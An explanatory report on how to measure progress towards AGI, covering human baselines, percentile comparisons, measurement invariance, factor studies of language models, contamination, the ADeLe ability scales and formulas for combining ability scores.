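In a hypothetical example, an evaluator gives a test of 40 questions about company accounts to a representative sample of 1,000 adults with upper secondary education and to 200 working bookkeepers. In the broad sample, 410 people score below 10, 790 below 20, 940 below 30 and 985 below 36. Among the bookkeepers, 0, 8, 50 and 140 people score below the same four cutoffs. Four successive versions of an AI system take the same test.

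| Version | Correct answers | Percentile in the broad sample | Percentile among bookkeepers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 41 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 79 | 4 |
| 3 | 30 | 94 | 25 |
| 4 | 36 | 98.5 | 70 |

Version 3 does better than 94% of the broad sample but only 25% of the bookkeepers. Someone who wants help with household accounts might reasonably care about the comparison with the broad sample, but a firm choosing between the system and a bookkeeper should care about the comparison with bookkeepers. On the 2023 scale, version 3 is still Emerging at this task, and version 4 is the first to be Competent.

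The choice of group also affects which improvements are visible. Between versions 1 and 2, the system gains 38 percentile points in the broad sample but only 4 among the bookkeepers. Between versions 3 and 4, it gains 4.5 points in the broad sample and 45 among the bookkeepers. A broad sample shows early progress well but places weak and good professionals within a few points of each other at the top of the scale. A skilled group separates those professionals more clearly but shows little of the early progress.

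The gap between the groups should be largest for specialist knowledge, and the 2026 list includes legal, financial and medical knowledge under memory. For those subjects, an evaluator could report one percentile among adults and another among professionals. That would cost more, but it would stop readers from mistaking "better than most adults" for "better than most professionals".

### The Kaggle contest

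To fill the gaps in the available tests, Google DeepMind launched a public contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. In the announcement, Burnell and colleagues invited new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The prizes totalled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in each of the five categories and $25,000 for each of the four best entries overall. Entries were open from 17 March to 16 April 2026, with results due on 1 June. Kaggle gave entrants leading AI models to try their tests on. The announcement did not offer them a panel of people to take the tests, so the contest was mainly a way to produce tasks for the protocol's first stage.

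zxsimon, who won a category prize, explains in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* how a two-person team built Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games that test executive functions. In the farm games, a player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes partway through, and the player may have to change strategy. Some models reasoned badly from the start, while others noticed the change but didn't act on it. In one game, Anthropic's Claude Haiku had spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It called this a critical mistake, then wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building.

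The battle games are a simplified version of Pokémon, with three creatures on each side and hidden rules about which type beats which. The player has to discover the rules by experiment, and in some versions they change during the game. In one game, Qwen3-30B, a fairly small model, found an ideal match-up on its third turn. It then re-tested its other creatures and didn't commit to a plan until around turn 13, just as the rules reversed. zxsimon also noticed that long written reasoning sometimes made models play worse, because they reconsidered their choices instead of following the evidence.

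All five human testers found the battle games trivial. This suggests a real difference between people and the models that failed, but five people are too few for a baseline. Even if all five won every game, the share of people who could do the same might be as low as 55%, at the 95% confidence level. The testers probably weren't a representative sample. And if the games are trivial for nearly everyone, they can help identify weak models but can't show whether a model is good or outstanding.

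A larger human study would also have to use Turn Bench's scoring rules. To save computing costs, the benchmark stops a farm game early and counts it as a win as soon as a model switches to the right strategy. A person who had to play on might still make a mistake and lose.

While working on a separate entry about metacognition, zxsimon looked for a better way to measure confidence than asking a model how sure it is. A bet can reveal confidence through the choice to answer or decline. Suppose a model gains 1 point for a right answer, loses 3 for a wrong one and gets nothing for declining. If it estimates its probability of being right as *p*, it can expect *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points from answering, which is positive only when *p* is above 75%. A model that answers is acting as if it is at least 75% sure, and changing the penalty tests other levels of confidence. This assumes that the player cares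 only about the average score. Many people dislike losses and might decline the bet even when they are 80% sure, so a human baseline would measure caution as well as self-knowledge.

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) includes a task from the same contest, though not necessarily a prize-winning one. This task also uses stated payoffs, and tests whether a model adjusts its behaviour to them in advance. The rest of the battery covers several of the neglected faculties, with 98 questions on learning, 90 on metacognition, 116 on social cognition and 60 on attention. Every question comes with prompts that test how well the model monitors its own answers. The learning questions use a small world of made-up words, so a model can't rely on memorised facts. The five original tasks have preregistered plans, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. The contest task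 was a later, exploratory addition.

Less information is available about the other winners. An opinion piece, nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, names one grand-prize winner, Eros GenAI's GAUGE, which measures whether models recognise their own uncertainty, but gives no results from it. The piece also repeats complaints from the forum Hacker News that another winning entry was obviously AI-generated, without naming the entry or examining its test. The complaint alone doesn't show that the entry was bad, because an AI could write a sound test, but it is a good reason to carry out the independent audit that the protocol already requires.

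### Human comparisons since March 2026

Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a full human baseline or a profile of a real system since proposing the protocol. Existing comparisons cover single benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar environments, AGI Society reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human. This is more informative than the share of environments it solved, because it compares the model's efficiency with people's measured efficiency. But a comparison with the median alone can't show whether Astra was at the 55th percentile or the 99th.

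In November 2026 Google DeepMind launched a benchmark for a different problem, models giving inconsistent answers. Kelly (2026), who also co-wrote the 2026 protocol, introduced the set of 544 prompts in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. Rojas (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the prompts are simple everyday questions, meant to test whether a model gets them right every time rather than just once. Another contest offers $50,000 for tasks that the best models still fail.

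Even here, a human baseline would help, because people also make mistakes on easy questions. Someone with an independent 99% chance of answering each question correctly would average between five and six mistakes in 544 questions and have only a 0.4% chance of a perfect score. Perfection may be the right standard for a system that millions of people rely on, but it is stricter than matching a careful person.

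### The OECD's expert ratings

Human baselines are slow and expensive to collect. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body made up mostly of rich countries, relied on expert judgement instead for its AI Capability Indicators, published in June 2025. The OECD worked with experts in AI and psychology to write nine scales: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation of objects; and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels, with a description of what an AI at each level can do. The experts judged which description best fitted the systems of late 2024, using benchmark results where suitable ones existed. They placed AI at level 2 or 3 on every scale, but those ratings are now badly out of date.

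The OECD orders its levels from what is easy for AI to what is hardest, and the top level, level 5, is meant to be roughly equivalent to human ability. A percentile scale is ordered by how people perform. An AI that moves from level 2 to level 3 can do something new, but the move doesn't show how many people it now outperforms. Level 5 still requires a choice of which people to compare the AI with, and experts make that choice by judgement rather than by testing anyone.

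A policymaker can read a written description and understand what a system can do, whereas the 70th percentile for executive functions means little without an explanation. Written descriptions also let experts rate abilities for which no good test exists. Burnell and colleagues left creativity off their list of faculties partly because the quality of a creative work is so subjective, but the OECD gave it a scale. However, the rating depends on who the experts are and how they interpret the descriptions. Two panels could disagree about whether a system is at level 3 or level 4, and without measurements of people they would have no common result to refer to.

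## Checking whether tests built for people measure the same ability in a machine

A human baseline shows where a machine's score falls among people's scores, but not whether the score means the same thing for a machine as for a person. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead.

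Psychologists validate a test by giving it to many people and studying how the scores vary. Digit span, the number of digits a person can repeat from memory, counts as a test of working memory because people who score well on it also tend to do well on other tasks that involve holding information in mind. A clinician can therefore use one score to predict others. If scores don't vary together in the same way among models, a model's long digit span doesn't support those predictions.

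The objection is to inferring a broader ability from success on a test. A model that passes a bar exam can answer bar exam questions, but passing does not show that it can be trusted with legal work. Sühr and colleagues cite three lawyers whom a US judge sanctioned for submitting fake cases generated by AI. The AGI Score and Google DeepMind's 2026 protocol both rely on this kind of inference, because they report results under names such as "memory" and "reasoning" instead of listing the tasks that a system completed.

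### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance across two groups if test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues use a definition from 1993:

F(*X* | *ξ* = *y*, *g*) = F(*X* | *ξ* = *y*).

Here *X* is the score, *ξ* is the ability, *g* is the group, and F is the distribution of scores. One group may score lower on average because its members have less of the ability, but members with the same ability should have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to.

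Digit span probably fails this condition when one group is people and the other is language models. An examiner reads the digits aloud, so a person has to answer from memory. A model receives the digits as text that stays in its input while it answers, so the task is closer to copying than remembering.

A simple formula shows what this does to the score. Suppose that

score = *α* + *λ* × ability + noise,

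where *λ* is the factor loading, or how strongly the ability affects the score, and *α* is the score of someone with average ability. In an invented example, *α* is 6.6 digits for people and *λ* is 1.2 digits per standard deviation of ability. A model that rereads its input always gets the maximum of 9, so its *α* is 9 and its *λ* is 0. Applying the human formula to that 9, and ignoring noise, puts the model (9 − 6.6)/1.2 = 2 standard deviations above the human average, or at about the 98th percentile for working memory. But since *λ* is zero for the model, the score contains no information about its working memory at all.

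One weaker form of invariance requires only *λ* to match. Suppose text input gave every model two extra digits, but a better memory still raised the score by as much as it does in people. An evaluator could safely compare models with one another, because they would all have the same bonus, but their human percentiles would all be too high. Any scale that grades machines against people therefore needs *α* to match as well.

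To test for invariance, researchers estimate these numbers separately in each group. Sühr and colleagues did this for a personality questionnaire. One item describes someone as "inventive, finds clever ways to do things". Among 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variation in answers. Across 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so open-mindedness explained only about 6%.

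This is weak evidence about AI in general. A hundred runs of one model differ only because its word choice is partly random, so they are more like one person filling in the form a hundred times than like a hundred people. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating a model as a population is disputable, but report that they also found no invariance when they gave the model different personas. A personality test also can't show whether tests of reasoning or memory fail in the same way, which would require scores from many different models.

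### How scores vary among models

The two main factor studies of language models cover models far weaker than today's, so they are now mostly of historical interest. They are still useful for checking whether the factor pattern found in people also appears in language models.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed published results for 29 models. Its lead author, Ryan Burnell, later led the work on the 2026 protocol. A later paper, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023), used a much larger sample, with 591 models in the version published in 2024.

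| | People, typically | 29 models | 591 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | varies | 27 | 12 |
| Average correlation between tests | 0.45 to 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Factors found | a general factor and several broad abilities | reasoning, comprehension and language modelling | a general factor, and one for knowledge and reading |
| Variation explained | 40 to 50% by the general factor | 82% by all three | 66% by the general factor |

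Models that do well on one test thus tend to do well on others, even more consistently than people do. But their scores did not show the more detailed pattern found in people. Ilić and Gignac chose their tests to represent four abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) model: fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge. When they fitted a statistical model with those four factors under a general one, it gave negative variances, which are impossible.

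A label based on human abilities can be wrong for a model, as happened with HellaSwag, one of their tests. It asks for the most plausible continuation of a short scene, such as a woman trying to bathe a dog that keeps running away. Ilić and Gignac classed it as fluid reasoning, but among their models it correlated at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two reasoning tests, and at 0.95 with a test they had classed as reading. In the 29-model study, HellaSwag also grouped with the comprehension tasks.

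This result might reflect a mislabelled test rather than a difference between people and machines. Ilić and Gignac describe their reasoning tests as acceptable at best, and they had no human scores on the same 12 tests to compare. They also point out that knowledge and reading are hard to separate in people; the two correlated at 0.91 in a study of 6,701 schoolchildren. A proper test of invariance would require giving the same battery to large groups of both people and models, which neither study did.

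The strong general factor is also easy to over-interpret. None of the 12 tests covered vision, short-term memory or speed, and similar tests naturally correlate. Half of the tests were also very long, which reduces random error and so raises correlations, although the six shortest tests still had an average correlation of 0.63. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on the general factor, with a correlation of 0.54. Sühr and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may correlate because they all reflect the computing power used in training. More computing power can improve a model at nearly everything, which would produce a general factor whether or not the models have anything like general intelligence. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the factor they found reflects intelligence or only achievement.

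The factors may also partly reflect how companies train models. In the 29-model study, models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling, which is predicting the next piece of a text (−0.50). Nothing in the human data corresponds to this kind of training. But these correlations are rough because the study had only 29 models, and the three-factor solution fitted the data poorly.

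The ADeLe Team, a group that has built ability scales for AI, makes a more basic criticism in *ADeLe: Why It Matters and Why the AI Community Should Adopt It*. Factor analysis finds only abilities on which the test-takers differ. If all models or none have an ability, the scores don't vary and no factor appears. The population of AI models also changes every few months, whereas the structure of human abilities is fairly stable. The team thinks this, along with narrow sets of tests, explains why one study found three factors, another found one main factor, and the research institute Epoch AI found two.

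Factor studies of models can show that a grouping of abilities found in people doesn't hold for machines, but they can't determine which abilities an AGI needs. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage on the AGI Score, so a factor analysis of models like these would miss that ability. Hendrycks and colleagues call it perhaps the most significant bottleneck on the way to AGI.

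Some psychologists also dispute the CHC model's list of human abilities. Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom challenged the model on empirical, clinical and policy grounds in a 2019 paper, *Challenges to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll Theory*. If psychologists revise the model, the ten headings of the AGI Score might need revising too, although most of the individual tasks would still be worth testing.

### An adult intelligence test given to ten models

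In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024), Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues gave ten models much of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, which psychologists normally give to one person at a time. Two clinical psychologists scored the answers and compared the scores with norms for people aged 25 to 29.

| Part of the test | Example task | Models' percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | explain how a kite and an aeroplane are alike | 98th or higher for eight of the ten |
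| Working memory | repeat digits forwards, backwards or in order | 99.5th or higher for most |
| Perceptual reasoning | choose the picture that completes a pattern | 0.1th to 10th for the six that accept images |

These percentiles describe models from 2023 and 2024 and are badly out of date, but the changes made to the test are still instructive. The researchers left out a task with physical blocks because the models couldn't move them. They also left out the speed tests because they saw no way to administer them that would allow a fair comparison with the human norms. Without a speed score, they couldn't calculate a full IQ for any model.

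Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that converting spoken tasks into text sometimes gave models an advantage, because the models could access the full context while answering. But they also kept the examiner's instruction to "Listen", which hurt one model. It replied "Okay, I'm listening!" instead of doing the task, a failure that shows it misunderstood the situation rather than that it had a poor memory.

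Repeating digits backwards or sorting them requires more than copying, so the working memory result still has some meaning. But the models did consistently worse on the arithmetic problems than on digit span, although both belong to the same working memory index. This gap would be expected if access to the text helped more with digits than with arithmetic. It doesn't prove that explanation, because a person can also be better at one than the other.

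A different test of "working memory" gave almost the opposite result. GPT-4 earned only 2 of the AGI Score's 10 points for it, both for text, because the other 8 require sounds, images or video. Neither result is wrong, because the tests measure different things. But someone who reads only the label might think that these models had either an exceptional working memory or a very poor one.

A digit span test that is fair to both people and language models is hard to design. An evaluator could show a model one digit at a time and delete each one before showing the next. But most language models keep temporary information in the text of the conversation, so deleting it might be more like removing part of a person's memory than hiding a sheet of paper. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) leave working memory and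 processing speed out of the abilities they measure because they consider them not very informative for AI.

### Memorised answers and familiar puzzles

Contamination, where a model has seen test questions in training, also breaks measurement invariance. Two test-takers with the same reasoning ability will get different scores if one of them already knows the answers.

Rewording the questions, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, gives a rough estimate of the damage. Suppose a model has memorised a share *m* of the answers and would get a share *p* of the questions right by working them out. Its score on the original test is then

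*m* + (1 − *m*) × *p*.

If the model gets 90% on the original questions and 75% on reworded ones, *p* is 0.75 and *m* is (0.90 − 0.75)/(1 − 0.75), or 60%. This assumes that the reworded questions are equally difficult and that memory doesn't help with them. If memory does help with some, the true share is higher than 60%.

Rewording test questions protects against memorised answers but not against heavy practice on one type of puzzle. Chollet (2019) explains in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that developers who know what kind of task a human intelligence test uses can work out a general solution themselves and build it into a program. ANALOGY, a program from the 1960s, was built this way. The intelligence in such a case belongs mostly to the programmer. A company today could do something similar by training a model on thousands of imitation puzzles, even if the real ones were private.

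The private, audited tasks in the 2026 protocol from Burnell and colleagues would therefore work best if testers also kept changing the type of task. Another remedy, used in work that Sühr and colleagues cite, is to train all the models further on the test task before comparing them, so that none has an advantage from earlier preparation. That makes comparisons between models fairer, but not comparisons with people who are seeing the task for the first time.

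Zhou and colleagues try to measure the effect of familiarity instead of removing it. They rate how unusual each question is on a scale they call "atypicality". If a model succeeds on common questions but fails on unusual ones that are otherwise equally demanding, familiarity probably explains some of its success.

### Workarounds and a model that keeps notes

A model can also get a good result by using one ability in place of another. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", and say they create a "brittle illusion of general capability". They discuss two in particular:

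- **Long context windows in place of long-term memory.** The context window is the text that a model can take in at once. A user can paste in an entire codebase or months of correspondence each time, instead of relying on the model to remember it. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and won't scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.
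- **Search in place of reliable recall.** A model that looks things up makes fewer mistakes, but the search conceals that it can't reliably access what it learned in training. It also conceals the lack of a memory that grows with experience.

In their 2026 protocol, Burnell and colleagues would judge what a system accomplishes, not how. They also prefer to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how their systems work inside and the parts may not be separable. Even an evaluator who could isolate the model would learn little about the product people use. They add that the human brain is also made up of different modules.

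They recognise that this approach can undermine a test. If a system searches the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the result measures its ability to search rather than its memory. They offer no general rule and say each test needs separate consideration.

A model's weights might never change, but it could write notes in text files and open them in later sessions. The AGI Score's memory tests, which use questions about something from an earlier session, are a good way to compare how the two positions apply to such a model.

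| Memory task | How the model with notes would probably do |
|---|---|
| Repeat a limerick from two days ago | very well, if it copied the limerick into a file |
| Answer questions about a 3,000-word story | well if it saved the whole story, less well if it saved a summary |
| Use someone's new weight a week later, without a reminder | well only if it noted the change and thinks to check |
| Match several voices to their speakers' names | badly, because text files can't store the sound of a voice |

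Under the AGI Score's rules, the model would probably get no credit for any of these. The tests forbid external tools, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't consider retrieving facts from a database a substitute for an integrated memory. They suggest that a real memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. But such a module could lose the limerick, while the notes would preserve it perfectly. It is odd for a test of what a system can do to credit the module and not the notes, because that rewards the mechanism rather than the result.

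Under the 2026 protocol, the notes would count if they were built into the system. But the protocol gives people the same tools as the AI, so the people in the baseline would need notebooks too. Nearly all of them could then copy out a limerick, so the test would be fair but too easy to distinguish a good memory from an average one.

The weight question is a better test because the system must recognise that a passing remark matters, keep it, and use it without being asked. A notebook doesn't guarantee any of that. Hendrycks and colleagues are right that notes can hide a weakness, but harder tasks could expose it even with notes allowed. An evaluator could run these tasks with and without the notes. The gap between the results would show how much the system depends on them, and readers who disagree about what counts as memory could each use the result they care about.

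### Scales built for AI

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to use psychometric methods to build tests for AI, starting with how models actually differ. AI researchers have an advantage over psychologists, because they can change a model's training data, or the order of the answers in a question, and observe the effect directly.

Zhou and colleagues made the most developed attempt so far in a 2026 *Nature* paper. They avoid the problem of an unstable population by grading the questions instead of comparing the models. Their system, ADeLe, has 18 scales, each with a written guide to what a question demands at each level. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two measure atypicality and volume.

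In one well-known question, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Where will Sally look for the marble? This question might be rated level 4 for understanding other minds, because the answer depends on Sally's false belief, but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

A language model applies the guides automatically. It rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale, producing 289,944 ratings. The researchers gave the questions to 15 models, plotted each model's success rate against the level of demand, and used the curves to estimate the model's ability on each scale. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model should fail because its ability on the second scale is too low.

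The volume scale accounts for questions that are long rather than deep. A model that gets 95% of simple additions right has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of getting all ten right in a set of ten. A test that gives credit only for a perfect set would make the model look much worse at arithmetic than it is. A separate measure records how easily someone could guess the answer, since lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions can make a model look better than it is.

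The same ratings can show what existing benchmarks measure. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks were supposed to test with those that their questions tested well. The overlap was 40% at best, and zero for nine of the 14, including sets based on two American admissions tests, the SAT and LSAT. The standard is strict because Zhou and colleagues expect a benchmark to have enough questions at every level of the ability it claims to test, and no demands on other abilities, so a zero for the LSAT set doesn't mean that its questions require no reasoning.

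The best evidence for the scales is that they help predict results on new questions. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple predictor on the demand ratings and measured how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question that a model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 50%. On types of task the predictor had not seen, it scored 85% for GPT-4o and between 73% and 84% for the other 14 models. This kind of prediction is what makes human tests useful.

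However, a scale could predict well while measuring something other than its label suggests. The ADeLe Team itself says the initial choice of abilities matters fairly little, provided researchers then build predictive models and keep the scales that prove relevant. The list of abilities also draws on human psychology, so it isn't the fresh start that Sühr and colleagues have in mind.

Chollet would probably object to the five knowledge scales, because he argues that a test of generality should ignore what a system already knows and focus on how well it learns new skills. Under that rule, the AGI Score would lose its 10 points for general knowledge and probably most of the 10 for mathematics. It would also no longer count much of what makes current models useful, so the rule suits a test of intelligence better than a test of whether AI can do people's work.

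ADeLe also needs updating, because its 15 models date from early 2025 or before and its first version covers only language models, not systems that work with images or control robots. *Scales++* (2025), by other researchers, uses 16 of ADeLe's scales to choose small sets of questions that make testing cheaper.

A model's ability level on these scales doesn't change when a stronger model appears, unlike its rank among competitors. But the level isn't a human percentile, so someone would still have to give the questions to people to use the scales for grading AGI. The ADeLe Team argues that the AGI Score and the 2026 protocol can't predict performance well because they lack general scales of this kind. Researchers could test this by using all three to predict how the same systems will do on the same new tasks, but they would first need a published profile of a real system under the 2026 protocol.

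## Combining ability scores into one number

Even perfectly valid tests would leave an evaluator with ten or more separate scores. Combining them into one number requires a formula, and the choice of formula can change a system's score by more than the difference between GPT-4's and GPT-5's scores.

### What a plain average assumes

The AGI Score gives each of its ten abilities the same maximum, so adding up the points amounts to taking a plain average. GPT-5's results from 2025, written as fractions, give

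(0.9 + 1 + 1 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.3) / 10 = 0.57, or 57%.

The order is knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, memory storage, memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed.

A plain average allows compensation, so a gain in one ability can offset a loss in another. It also uses equal weights, so a point for hearing counts as much as a point for reasoning. Someone can reject either assumption and keep the other. For example, if reasoning has a larger weight, it takes a larger gain in hearing to offset a loss in reasoning, but a large enough gain still offsets it.

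Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that high scores on some abilities can compensate for low scores on others. A system with perfect scores on nine abilities and zero on long-term memory storage would score 90%, but they say a form of "amnesia" would severely limit it. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which is hard to reconcile with simply adding up the scores. They offer the total for convenience and recommend publishing the ability profile with it.

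### Changing the weights

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, but they accept that other weights could be reasonable. Dropping speed, for example, would change GPT-5's score from 57 out of 100 to 54 out of 90.

| Weights | GPT-5's total |
|---|---|
| Equal | 57% |
| Speed left out | 60% |
| Memory storage counted twice | 52% |
| Working memory, storage and retrieval all counted twice | 50% |
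| Reynolds's illustrative weights | 64% |

Reynolds argues that equal weights are not neutral, because using them assumes that every ability matters equally. The alternative weights are based partly on how strongly each ability correlates with the general factor *g* in people, and partly on a judgement about which abilities the others depend on. Reasoning gets a weight of 14% and speed gets 6%.

Reynolds's main example against equal weighting is a system that can't store memories, but the illustrative weights reduce memory storage from 10% to 7% of the total, which raises GPT-5's score. Reynolds calls the weights a starting point that other researchers might reasonably change. Even so, changing the weights is a poor way to address the problem, because counting storage twice lowers GPT-5's total by only five points.

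Reynolds's practical advice is better: evaluators should publish the equal-weight total next to a range of totals from other weights. A gap of more than 10 points suggests an uneven profile in which the weights matter, and a gap of less than 5 suggests that equal weighting did no harm. GPT-5's gap of 7 falls in between.

If each ability's weight can range from 5% to 15%, GPT-5's total can range from 43.5% to 70.5%. But no set of weights puts GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 did at least as well on all ten abilities. The weights matter much more for judging how far a model is from 100%, and for comparing two models with different strengths.

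### Means that penalise weakness

A generalised mean limits compensation directly. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ and an exponent *p*, it is

M_p = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*).

With *p* = 1 the formula gives the plain average. Lower exponents give low scores more influence. As *p* approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the scores' product. At *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score.

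*VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that make long videos, gives the example of two sets of scores, (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0.75, 0.05). Both average 0.6, but their geometric means are 0.600 and 0.335. In the second set, a tiny improvement to the 0.05 raises the geometric mean 20 times as much as an equal improvement to the 1 would, whereas both improvements would raise a plain average equally.

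For GPT-5, an exponent of one half means averaging the square roots of the ten scores and squaring the result. The square roots add up to 7.005, so their average is 0.7005, and squaring that gives about 49%. The geometric mean is 0, because GPT-5 scored 0 for memory storage and any product that includes a zero is zero.

Researchers handle that zero in different ways. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), which proposes another index for AGI, gives a total score of zero if any axis is zero. Others replace zeros with a small number, called a floor. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which rates how economically organisations use AI, sets its floor at a billionth and says the effect on other scores should be negligible. That may be true for organisations with no zeros, but GPT-5's result is determined by the choice of floor.

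| Value used in place of zero | GPT-5's geometric mean |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.000000001 | 8% |
| 0.000001 | 15% |
| 0.01 | 39% |

No test could distinguish these four values, so the geometric mean of a profile containing a zero gives very little information beyond the zero.

How abilities are grouped can also change the combined score. Reynolds notes that the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model has a single broad ability for storing and retrieving long-term memories, which the AGI Score splits in two. Merging the two gives GPT-5 a score of 4 out of 20 for long-term memory. If the merged ability keeps the weight of both, the plain average stays at 57%, but the geometric mean rises from 0 to 49%.

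### Fourati's coherence measure

Fourati avoids choosing one exponent by averaging over a range of them. The measure is the average height of the curve of M_p between *p* = −1 and *p* = 1:

½ ∫ M_p d*p*, taken from −1 to 1.

Scores of zero are replaced with 0.000001. Fourati considers the plain average too generous, but finds that very low exponents hide real progress because the combined score hardly changes until the weakest ability improves. The exponent range from −1 to 1 is a compromise.

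| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1 (plain average) | 27% | 58% |
| *p* = ½ | 16% | 50% |
| *p* = 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
| *p* = −½ | 0% | 0% |
| *p* = −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's measure | 7% | 24% |

With GPT-5's corrected total of 57% instead of 58%, the measure comes to about 23%.

The range of exponents has a large effect on that result. When the exponent is negative, a single score of zero brings the mean close to zero, so nearly half of the range adds almost nothing. Averaging over exponents from 0 to 1 instead would give GPT-5 about 45%.

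The system that Hendrycks and colleagues warn about, perfect except for memory storage, would score about 38% on Fourati's measure, below the 40% for a system that scored 40% on every ability. That ranking may suit someone who wants an assistant for a year-long project, but it would be strange for someone who wants a translator.

A single point can also change Fourati's measure sharply. If GPT-5 had earned 1 of the 10 points for memory storage, its AGI Score would have risen from 57% to 58%, but Fourati's measure would have risen from 23% to about 48%. Fourati sees such jumps as a strength because they reward developers for fixing a model's worst weakness. They are also a reason for caution, because two graders could easily disagree about one point.

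A later version of Fourati's paper applies the formula to 17 benchmarks from Google DeepMind's late-2025 evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro and gives the model a combined figure of 67%. The paper's raw results are enough to calculate the rest of the table.

| Model | Plain average | Geometric mean | Fourati's measure | Lowest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.9% | 67% | 67% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.2% | 40% | 37% | 1.0% |
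| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5% | 42% | 40% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.2% | 36% | 33% | 0.5% |

GPT-5.1 beats Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the plain average but loses on the stricter measures, largely because it scored 3.5% on a test of understanding screenshots, while Claude scored 36.2%. The plain average does not show this difference in how balanced the two models' abilities are.

All four models score lowest on MathArena Apex, a set of very hard contest problems. Leaving it out would raise GPT-5.1's geometric mean from 40% to 50%. Failing to read a screenshot is a clearer weakness than failing problems that hardly anyone can solve, but a strict mean treats both as gaps. Such a mean makes sense only if a low score means roughly the same thing on every test. The AGI Score comes closer to meeting this condition than raw benchmark percentages do, because its abilities all refer to some human standard.

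Fourati accepts that any total depends on the tests used to calculate it, and that a percentage can't represent progress towards AGI unless the tests cover every essential ability. Fourati also says that no single number, including this one, can fully capture general intelligence.

### Does the penalty rest on evidence?

Fourati argues for penalising imbalance because people who are good at one mental ability tend to be good at others, limits on working memory or speed can hold back reasoning, and the weakest component often limits an engineered system. Fourati also compares the measure with outside benchmarks. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, both closer to 24% than to 58%.

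The benchmark comparison is weak because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average of ability scores have different units, and the puzzle designers could have made the first figure almost anything by choosing easier or harder puzzles. The two figures also don't match in Fourati's later results, where Gemini 3 Pro gets 67% on the measure and 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2.

People who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others, but this correlation doesn't rule out one strength making up for the lack of another. Better evidence would come from testing whether extra skill in one ability makes up for too little of another on tasks that need both.

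Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tried something close to this. They gave 1,040 planning questions to open models with up to 27 billion parameters and fitted item-response models to the answers. In their compensatory version, the chance of a correct answer depends on the sum of two abilities:

σ(*θ*₁ + *θ*₂ − *d*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

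In the non-compensatory version, the model has to clear two separate hurdles, and the chances multiply:

σ(*θ*₁ − *b*₁) × σ(*θ*₂ − *b*₂).

Here *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the abilities, and *d*, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are difficulties. Suppose a model is 3 units above what a question requires on one ability and 3 units below on the other. The surplus cancels the shortage in the first formula, which gives 50%. The second gives 0.95 × 0.05, or about 5%.

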